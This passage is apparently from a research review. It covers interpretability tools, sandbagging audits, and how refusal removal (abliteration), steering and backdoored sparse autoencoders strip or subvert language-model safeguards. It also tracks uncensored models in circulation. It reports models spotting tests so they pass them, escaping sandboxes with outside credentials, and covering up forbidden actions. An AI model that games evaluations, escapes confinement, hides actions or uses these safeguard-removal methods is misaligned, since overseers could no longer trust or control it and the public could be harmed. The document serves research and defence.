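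The evidence is still limited. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, which is too few to estimate how often any method succeeds. They tried SAEs only after everyone knew the answers, so although the SAEs showed some promise, they might not have changed the outcome of a blind test. The red team also trained its models directly to fool evaluators, as a malicious developer might. Sandbagging that arose by accident could be easier or harder to detect.

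### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs are among the most expensive interpretability tools to make, so it matters whether they outperform cheaper ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from comparing them with simpler probes on practical tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a commentary on the field, similarly concludes that attempts to use maps of features for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

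Probes have an advantage in such a comparison because the analyst fits them to the property in question, while an SAE may split the relevant information among many features or lose some of it. SAEs should be more useful when the analyst doesn't know what the fault is. AuditBench tests that situation, and SAEs gave little benefit on average there too, despite their success with the bias against regulation.

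In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had shifted over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical safety problems where it could measure progress.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, February 2026) reports more favourable results for SAEs. The researchers, from Apple and ETH Zurich, used SAEs to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They recorded the SAE features on the words of a harmful request, both on its own and inside a jailbreak prompt, and kept the features that changed consistently across many such pairs.

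While the model runs, the defence moves the selected features back towards their values in the plain request:

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Here z is the list of SAE features, Δ is the average difference between the plain and jailbroken versions, and α is the strength of the correction. The list m has a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so only the selected features change. If a selected feature averages 0.9 in the plain requests and 0.3 in the jailbroken ones, its entry in Δ is 0.6, and at α = 1 the defence raises a reading of 0.3 to 0.9.

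An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so Assogba and colleagues add the rebuilding error back after the correction. What remains is the decoded shift:

h′ = h + αW(m ⊙ Δ)

where h is the original activation and W is the matrix of weights in the SAE's decoder. For fixed settings, the term after h is always the same vector. The SAE helps the developer choose this vector, but the finished defence is ordinary steering and no longer needs the SAE to run.

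Assogba and colleagues tested the method on thirteen jailbreak attacks and four small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured how much it improved safety and reduced usefulness, which they judged by general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. On all four models, it gave a better trade-off than steering with a difference of averages taken directly from the activations. The advantage was particularly clear on types of attack they had not used to select the features.

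With the SAE defence, models still followed ordinary instructions less well as their safety scores rose. On three of the four models, a method that retrains the model against disturbances to its activations reached a higher maximum safety score, but it offered no way to adjust the trade-off afterwards. On the Llama model, the two methods were about equally safe, and the SAE defence kept the model much more useful.

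This does not overturn the negative results. Assogba and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to change and had 2,020 pairs of prompts to learn it from, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault has neither. Their study was also about changing a model, while the lie-detection comparisons were about reading one. Tigges and colleagues found that a sentiment direction can work well for one of these purposes and poorly for the other, and the same may be true of SAE features.

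### Pre-release assessments and incident investigations

Developers now use model internals to check whether their other safety tests work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues report that the model had become much better at recognising tests and at choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with recognising tests, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

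This is one of the clearest practical uses of internals, because the ordinary tests had given a misleading result. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites steering a model so that it does not "think it's being tested" as an example of what work on internals can add to other methods. The 8% figure needs some caution, however, because steering can itself cause bad behaviour, much as honesty steering produced false admissions in AuditBench. Testers therefore also need to check the effect of subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size.

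Similar doubts arose over a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic placed it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

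Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It drew on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. Using several kinds of evidence protects an assessment if one of them fails, but makes it hard to measure how much interpretability contributed.

Anthropic's research priorities have moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier described the goal of interpretability as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal how a model works. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

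One of Lindsey's reasons is that the reasoning models write out before they answer may be giving monitors less useful evidence. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the success of black-box tools in AuditBench will be a poor guide to their performance on newer models, and monitors that read activations will become more important.

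The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what in the situation caused a model to act as it did, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability. The organisers of an auditing game can tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one because they know the right answer. Investigators of a real incident don't, so they have to test their explanation by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Outsiders cannot repeat that test on a closed model unless the developer gives them access.

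### Publication or a few chosen auditors

All these experiments compare auditors with and without a tool. None compares publishing a tool with giving it to a few trusted auditors, which is the choice a developer faces.

For closed models, a small group may get most of the benefit from published interpretability tools, because downloading a tool does not give someone access to the developer's internal resources. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes OpenAI as offering them internal resources such as model checkpoints and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

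Publishing tools can be more useful when the model has open weights. Assogba and colleagues built their defence with SAEs that other groups had already published, and the SAEs in AuditBench came from a public release by Goodfire. Publication helped safety research in both cases, but neither is an example of an outsider finding an unknown fault in a model that people were using.

The AuditBench figures allow a rough calculation of what extra auditors might be worth. With chat alone, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. If twenty auditors each had that chance of success and worked independently, the probability that at least one would find it is:

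1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%

A single agent with an activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. For this fault, one auditor with a suitable tool would do better than twenty without it. But nobody knows in advance which tool will suit an unknown fault, and the same oracle did not help with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Twenty auditors who all use the same tool are also likely to miss the same things, so their chances of success are not fully independent. Publication would help most if it attracted people who combined the tool with different methods or asked different questions.

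Researchers could directly compare private and public release of a tool by giving the same set of faulty and healthy models to a few selected teams with the private version and to a larger community with the published one. They would need to compare the faults each group confirmed, the time it took and the number of false reports someone had to check. AuditBench's models and the list of their hidden behaviours are both public, so a blind contest between human auditors would need new models.

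## Experiments on attacks that use model internals

Attackers have an easier task than auditors because they already know which behaviour they want to change. Most experiments on attacks that use model internals target a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, and most use open-weight models.

### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, much as in the film-review example. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list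 the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction is a cause of refusal and not only correlated with it.

Llama 3 8B refused 95% of harmful test requests normally and 1% with the direction erased. A second model, trained to recognise harmful text, classified 97% of Llama's answers as safe before the direction was erased and 15% afterwards. The two measures differ because a model can comply without producing anything dangerous, as when one edited model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with what was in effect a recipe for a bath bomb.

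Erasing the direction from the weights has the same effect as erasing it while the model runs. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 23% under its default system prompt (the standing instructions its developer supplies) and 80% without it. Anyone who runs the weights can omit the system prompt, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk of an open release.

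The edited models scored on average less than 1% lower than before on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The largest drop was 6.3 points in mathematics, for Qwen 7B. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

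Other behaviour may change more than these tests show. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that measures the side effects of steering on three small models, reports that steering against refusal often damaged moral judgement, by up to 26%. An edited model can therefore keep its knowledge and still behave differently in conversations unrelated to refusal.

Later research has also complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal, and work by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusal from the recognition of harm. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds a different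 direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible tasks.

Steering along any of these 11 directions nevertheless had a similar effect, apparently because the different types of refusal share a core set of features. The 2024 paper had found a way to control refusal without describing the whole mechanism. That is enough for an attacker, but a defender who monitors only one direction may miss the others.

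### What interpretability added to fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues published their code with the paper and argued that this was acceptable because people already knew that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of open-weight models. The new method made this "marginally" easier, they wrote, and did not substantially alter the risk of releasing weights. They also hoped that agreement among scientists about how weak the safeguards were would inform policy and research.

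This argument is about marginal risk, so it depends on how good the alternative, fine-tuning, already was. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. The same year, Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards of Llama 2 70B by fine-tuning for less than $200. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of their method at less than $5 for a model of that size.

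They also compared the two methods directly on Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Original model | Direction erased | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Answers judged safe | 97% | 15% | 8% |
| Error in predicting its own ordinary answers | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.273 |
| Sample harmful answers needed | – | None | A few hundred |

Interpretability did not make the attack more successful. The new method produced answers judged unsafe 85% of the time, compared with 92% for the next-best method. However, the edit disturbed the model's ordinary behaviour less (third row of the table).

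The difference in price is weak evidence that the method made attacks much easier, because the $5 and $200 figures come from separate studies and neither sum would stop a determined attacker. Fine-tuning was also quick, taking about ten minutes for the 8B model on one data-centre processor. The method's larger advantage was that it needed less preparation. Fine-tuning required someone to collect harmful answers and check that they were good examples, while erasing the direction required only a list of harmful requests.

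Fine-tuning has since lost most of that disadvantage. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites a reinforcement-learning method that removes safeguards using a single prompt with no sample answer. Publishing the refusal direction therefore probably did little to help people who could already train models. It may have helped people without that skill more, once programmers built tools that use the direction and require no knowledge of the research.

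### Steering that weakens safeguards unintentionally

Steering a model for some other purpose can also weaken its refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama 3 8B then complied with 17% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 10%.

The random vectors are unlikely to have succeeded by pointing along the refusal direction. The activations of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, and in a space of that size a random vector typically has a cosine of about

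1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

with any fixed direction, which makes the two almost perpendicular. A vector that defeated refusal on one request also tended to fail on others, whereas erasing the refusal direction works on most requests at once. Large disturbances of many kinds seem able to upset refusal.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the same test with features from the SAE that Goodfire had published for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with these features produced harmful answers 11% of the time, and even the most damaging feature worked on only 49 of the 100 requests. The most damaging features represented innocuous concepts such as "brand identity", so a publisher can't make an SAE safe by deleting the features with alarming names.

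The size of these effects is uncertain. The 2025 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gave a range of 2% to 27% for random steering and found SAE features 2 to 4 points more harmful under the same conditions. The abstract of the version for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lowers the range to 1% to 13% and calls the potential of SAE features only "comparable". The more detailed figures from the 2025 version may need a similar reduction.

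The revision weakens the case for withholding SAEs. If random vectors do about as much damage, keeping an SAE private does not prevent this kind of failure. Erasing the refusal direction would also be a much more effective way to get harmful answers from an open-weight model.

Users of hosted steering services can attack a model without having its weights. Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's public service, with its default settings, to amplify the "brand identity" feature. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote a scam email after an initial refusal. The researchers also built a stronger attack by combining random vectors that had each worked on one request. This attack required only the ability to steer the model and read its answers. It raised Falcon 3 7B's compliance with other requests from 5.7% to 63.4%, but worked poorly on Qwen 2.5 32B. Providers that offer steering therefore need to check the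 steered model's outputs, even if they never release the weights.

Steering vectors designed for ordinary purposes cause similar problems. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, such as examples of a required output format, weakened refusal and made jailbreaks more successful. This happened partly because the vectors made the model less likely to open with a typical refusal phrase. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In its most striking example, steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%.

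Safety tests of the original model don't cover these failures. *Steering Externalities* recommends that developers try to break the steered version before they deploy it. Publishers of steering libraries could include a refusal test that users can run on each new vector.

### Attacks that carry over to closed models

An attacker without access to a closed model's internals can compute an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open models to find strings of seemingly meaningless text that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, though the success rate varied greatly between companies.

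Strings that have to work on many models succeed less often. In a comparison published by Arditi and colleagues, strings computed for one request and one model worked 34.5% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 83.5% on Qwen 14B. Strings computed across several requests and models worked 16.8% of the time on Llama and 46.0% on Qwen. Arditi and colleagues computed 100 strings and chose the one that worked on a wide range of requests. Citing a 2024 study by Meade and colleagues, they said it was unclear whether strings transfer to closed models.

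The researchers also used the refusal direction to see why their chosen string worked on Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests normally produced strong activity along the direction, and the string reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that usually attend to the harmful instruction attended to the string instead. This is only one string on one small model, but here the same discovery helped researchers understand an attack that others had already published.

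These results do not measure how often such strings work on the closed models of 2026. They probably work less often than in 2023. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers of leading closed models combine safety training with content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies. A string that stops the model refusing may still fail to get an answer past a classifier. Withholding interpretability tools would do little to prevent this attack, since it needs only an open model's weights.

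### Tampering with the tools

Someone who tampers with an interpretability tool can attack the people who use it. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour, in sparse autoencoders for three models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, without changing the language models.

People who use an SAE for steering often put the decoder's reconstruction of an activation, D(z), back into the model. Ahlers and colleagues retrained only the decoder. For any given activation, an analyst therefore sees the same features as with the original SAE, but the tampered SAE passes a different activation to the rest of the model. The attack does not affect someone who only reads the features.

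The hidden behaviour was a harmless one in which the model added a line that prints "Hello World" to the programs it wrote. The model never did this with the original SAEs. With the tampered SAEs, the median success rate across the layers tested was 92.4% for Gemma, 87.8% for Qwen and 88.1% for Llama. Gemma's and Qwen's programs passed their tests almost as often with the tampered SAEs as with the originals. The original SAE had already reduced Llama's pass rate from 67.6% to a median of 20.1%, so a Llama user might have blamed poor programs on the SAE's ordinary faults.

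Common measures of SAE quality also often changed little, but one of them, the share of its predictive performance that the model keeps with the SAE in place, fell from 76.8% to 60.5% at one Qwen layer.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour appear only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and not when it gave 2023. The tampered SAE succeeded on 98.6% of tasks at the best Gemma layer, but the median across all layers was between 9% and 14% for the three models. A reliable hidden trigger is therefore possible but much harder to produce than a constant change. The experiments used one obvious line of code, so they do not show whether the method could insert a subtle security flaw.

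*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes a related risk, that a contributor to shared steering data could alter the paired examples that other people use to compute a vector. A user might think the vector only makes a model write in bullet points, when it also suppresses refusal.

Ahlers and colleagues suggest that publishers sign their SAE files and provide cryptographic hashes so that users can check that a copy matches the original. They also suggest comparing the model's outputs with and without the SAE, and varying details that should not matter, such as dates. They tested none of these safeguards. Signatures would reveal a substituted file but not one that its own publisher had tampered with.

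This risk gives developers a reason to control where copies come from, which they can do while still publishing openly. Withholding an official SAE could increase the risk if users turned to unofficial copies that nobody had checked.

### Defences against refusal removal

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Defences for open-weight models can at best make removing them slow or expensive, or make the resulting model less useful.

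Several groups have tried to make refusal harder to find or remove. Some train a model to spread refusal over more of its answer, and others simulate the attack during training so that the model learns to refuse despite it. The developers of one defence of the second type reported that variants of the attack still succeeded in 49% to 68% of cases, according to Russinovich's review of this work. Another defence planted a decoy signal so that attackers would erase the wrong direction. When attackers recalculated the direction for the defended model, their success rate returned to 65%.

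Later researchers also broke TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to stop people fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes, while preserving the model's abilities. Russinovich also cites a large benchmark in which fine-tuning was the most effective type of attack and existing defences became less effective when testers varied the attack. Even a perfect defence against erasing a direction would therefore leave attackers with fine-tuning, which works at least as well.

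Filtering the training data, the partial fix described earlier, works better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues report that it can give lasting protection when it removes whole areas of science, but does not produce durable refusal. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective, and it is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the closely related skills defenders need.

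Russinovich's own defence, Fool's Gold, is meant to make a model's answers unreliable after attackers remove its refusals, rather than to prevent the removal. The released model behaves normally. Without its refusals, it answers hazardous chemical and biological questions fluently, but many of the answers contain a critical error. Training produces this behaviour by simulating the published attack, so the defence depends on knowledge that attackers also have.

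A preliminary experiment on Qwen3-14B used a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers. After training with the simulated attack, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its answers as released and in 99.98% once its refusals had been removed. After ordinary training, it wrote the marker in 78.31% of its answers as released and in 0.14% once its refusals had been removed. Simulating the attack during training therefore tied the behaviour to the attacked state.

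Russinovich then tested the full defence on eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. Across those seven, an AI judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of answers after the attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. But attackers can ask the same question many times. By combining 64 answers from Qwen3-14B, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested, and the share was considerably higher for other models. If the attacker could also check which answers were correct, the share for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%.

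The defence fails if an unprotected copy of the model is public, so it can't protect models that developers have already released. It has no effect on ordinary jailbreaks or on attackers who can get the correct information elsewhere. A false procedure could itself be dangerous, and Russinovich says that safe deployment would require closer control of the errors than he achieved. False answers would also mislead a legitimate researcher who removed refusal to study what the model knows. Only its developer has tested the defence so far, and several earlier defences looked stronger before other people attacked them.

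## Refusal-removal tools and altered models in circulation

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing their code made it only marginally easier to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In little more than two years, programmers turned their method into a tool that runs from a single command, people uploaded thousands of altered models, and companies began selling access to them.

### From a research result to a paid service

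People were making "uncensored" models before the refusal direction was known. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how cybercriminals use such models, describes two older methods, which are to train a model further on harmful text or on text with all the refusals deleted. Removing the refusal direction requires no training, so it takes less computation. Lin and colleagues also found that the sites hosting uncensored models offer ready-made scripts for producing them.

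Early users of the new method still needed some understanding of how a language model works internally. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey covering January 2024 to early March 2026, reports that many worked with TransformerLens, an open software library that interpretability researchers use to examine activations. A general analysis tool therefore helped people remove safeguards.

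Heretic, a free program released in late 2025 by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, removed most of that requirement by automating the whole procedure. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025. In November, people used it to make 132 new models, 55.5% of that month's total, and Heretic's share in early 2026 was 54%. Production rose from about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

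Heretic probably did not cause all of this growth. If it accounted for 54% of the 338 models, people using other methods were still making about 155 a month, well above the earlier average. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals gave no sign of how they were made. But there were also more open models to alter and more interest in altering them. Heretic is unlikely to have merely replaced older methods, because their output did not fall.

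Heretic's users were also less likely to publish only one model (about 49%, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning). This fits the earlier suggestion that a packaged tool would mainly help people who could not train models themselves.

Another public tool, OBLITERATUS, followed in March 2026, just as 10a Labs was finishing its collection, so the survey can't show what it added.

In September 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai began offering altered models as a hosted service. Customers use the models through a web browser or an API and need no hardware of their own, which matters most for large models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the service includes a version of GLM-5.3, and that the company wants to support offensive security work and tests that ordinary models refuse to help with. Its co-founder argues that defenders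 have to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Critics expect people to use the service for harm.

Abliteration.ai has given up much of the oversight that hosted access allows. SC Media reports that the company lets customers set their own guardrails and is working on preventing violence, but had not introduced robust identity checks. According to Fame Systems, the company considers such checks a poor way to separate legitimate from abusive use, and keeps operational metadata but no prompts or answers from regular model access. Not keeping prompts and answers protects security testers' confidential work, but may leave investigators with little to examine after an abuse.

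Venice.ai, a marketplace with 144 mainstream and uncensored models, was in this business before Abliteration.ai. It commissioned an uncensored version of a model from the French company Mistral and also sells a model altered with Heretic. 10a Labs found 73 copies of the commissioned model that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

### How many altered models there are

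Published counts range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because they include different things. One comes from NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, and another from Weidmann himself.

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any |
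| Over 6,000 | NPR, May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated |
| 12,360 | 10a Labs, September 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets |
| Over 3,500 | Weidmann, May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, by his own account |

Lin and colleagues could not test hundreds of thousands of models, so they traced how models were related. Starting from 1,218 models they already knew to be uncensored, they drew a graph linking 17,104 models to one another and to their training data. A program then inferred the status of the others. For instance, a model trained from an uncensored parent on harmful text was probably uncensored too. They tested a random sample of 84 models from their final list and found no mistakes, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above 4%.

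The list is reliable by its own definition, but that definition is broad. It includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads, because the developer released the model without safeguards, not because anyone removed them.

10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages, went through everything published by 15 prolific producers, and collected 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected 30% as irrelevant. No person checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The keyword search also misses any model whose maker didn't advertise the change. The total is close to the one from 2025 largely by coincidence.

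Two-thirds of the 12,360 models are compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs calculates an average of 2.4 copies per original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and without that producer the average falls to 1.9.

NPR's figure, up from about 600 in 2024, covers only abliterated models, not those altered by fine-tuning. It is still much larger than 10a Labs' count of originals, probably because Hugging Face lists originals and copies together and because NPR's figure is a few months more recent. NPR also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. NCITE found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber models whose refusals were removed by other methods.

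Weidmann's claim of more than 3,500 models is harder to reconcile with the survey, but it is plausible if he counted copies. At 338 originals a month for four and a half months, 54% of them made with Heretic, there would have been about 820 Heretic originals by early March. Adding 2.4 copies of each brings the total to about 2,800, which could have passed 3,500 in two more months. If he meant only originals, either he overstated the number or 10a Labs missed most of them.

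### Downloads and applications

Weidmann also said in May that people had downloaded Heretic's models 13 million times. By late 2026 he claimed more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, which summarises a report by the German technology publisher heise. Neither figure comes with an independent check. Even an accurate download count would not give the number of users, since one person or automated system can request the same file many times.

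Software built on the models is better evidence that people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them and security tools 16%. An automated classification, similar to the one GPT-5 made of the models, labelled 411 of the projects (25%) explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Most of the projects are obscure, with an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's count of the users who have bookmarked a project.

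The number of these projects appearing each month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. Heretic had little to do with this growth, which began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the program came out. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, accounted for 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Being able to run a model easily therefore mattered more to people building applications than having thousands of others to choose from.

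### What altered models will answer

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carries a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. Journalists used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the toxicity of ricin that the original had refused. The newspaper and Alice, a company that tests AI systems for developers, also report that a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

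Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Notifying them would have made little difference to the models already in circulation. Google replied that abliteration was a known problem for all open models. Weidmann told the newspaper that he had removed the refusal behavior from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

At a closed-door briefing on 22 April, NCITE let members of the US Congress question models without safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes the event. NCITE's researchers had also asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman asked a model how to kidnap a member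 of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

These demonstrations show that altered models answer and are easy to make, but not that their answers were correct or better than what a search engine would have found. NCITE also concealed the names of the models in its briefing, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which could draw an isolated person further into those plans. Accuracy would matter less for that kind of harm, which none of these tests measured.

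Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, ran a more systematic test in 2026. Its pilot benchmark graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The questions covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse that the organisation had identified. Each model got one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Two of the 27 were publicly available models that third parties had stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

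The ordinary models were less strict than those two figures might suggest. Across the whole pilot, only 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of all responses helped with a weapon or an attack more than an ordinary search would.

The reason a user gave also made a large difference. Models complied 17% of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when it presented the same request as research. Anyone can make that change without a tool. For an attacker willing to lie, the gain from a stripped model is therefore closer to the difference between 42% and 89–100% than to the full 89–100%. A fairer estimate would compare each stripped model with its original on the same questions.

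Altering a model does not always remove every refusal. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models from Hugging Face complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### Evidence of harm

Lin and colleagues looked for criminal services that run on uncensored models. They began with seven directories of AI tools, examined 188 web applications and found 52 that used such models. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Some of these services appear to earn significant revenue. Muah.AI reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial hacking chatbots such as WormGPT.

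This is good evidence of a market, but it covers a wide range of conduct. The study's four categories of cybercrime are malicious code, hacking help, sexual role-play and sexual storytelling. Some of the role-play involved children, but much sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries. The listings are records of what people offered or asked for, so they do not show how many computers anyone broke into, or whether a criminal with an ordinary chatbot would have managed as well.

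The most relevant record on violence is Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI had given operational help. The cases involved at least 11 different AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, but the total does not show how many of those deaths, if any, AI made possible. The published figures do not link any of the cases to a model whose refusals had been removed.

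The specific cases that officials and journalists describe tend to involve ordinary chatbots. The House Committee on Homeland Security mentions a shooting at Florida State University in which the suspect allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT beforehand. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence.

Two anecdotes in NPR's report come closest to showing a link with altered models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building, but the claim is unverified and doesn't identify the model. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, but that person may never have followed the advice.

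The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. A model with its refusals removed can run on a private computer, where no company sees the conversation, and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct. An investigator who seizes a laptop may not recognise an altered model or think to look for one. Many altered models are small, which may limit the danger for now. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. But open models have historically trailed the leading closed ones by only six to twelve months, according to the *Irish Times* article, so altered models will become more capable too.

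Models without guardrails also have legitimate uses. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter said that police could use them to simulate attacks. Weidmann's defence was political. He objected to a few companies deciding what an AI may discuss, and argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. Nobody has measured these benefits better than the harms.

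### Stopping a tool once copies exist

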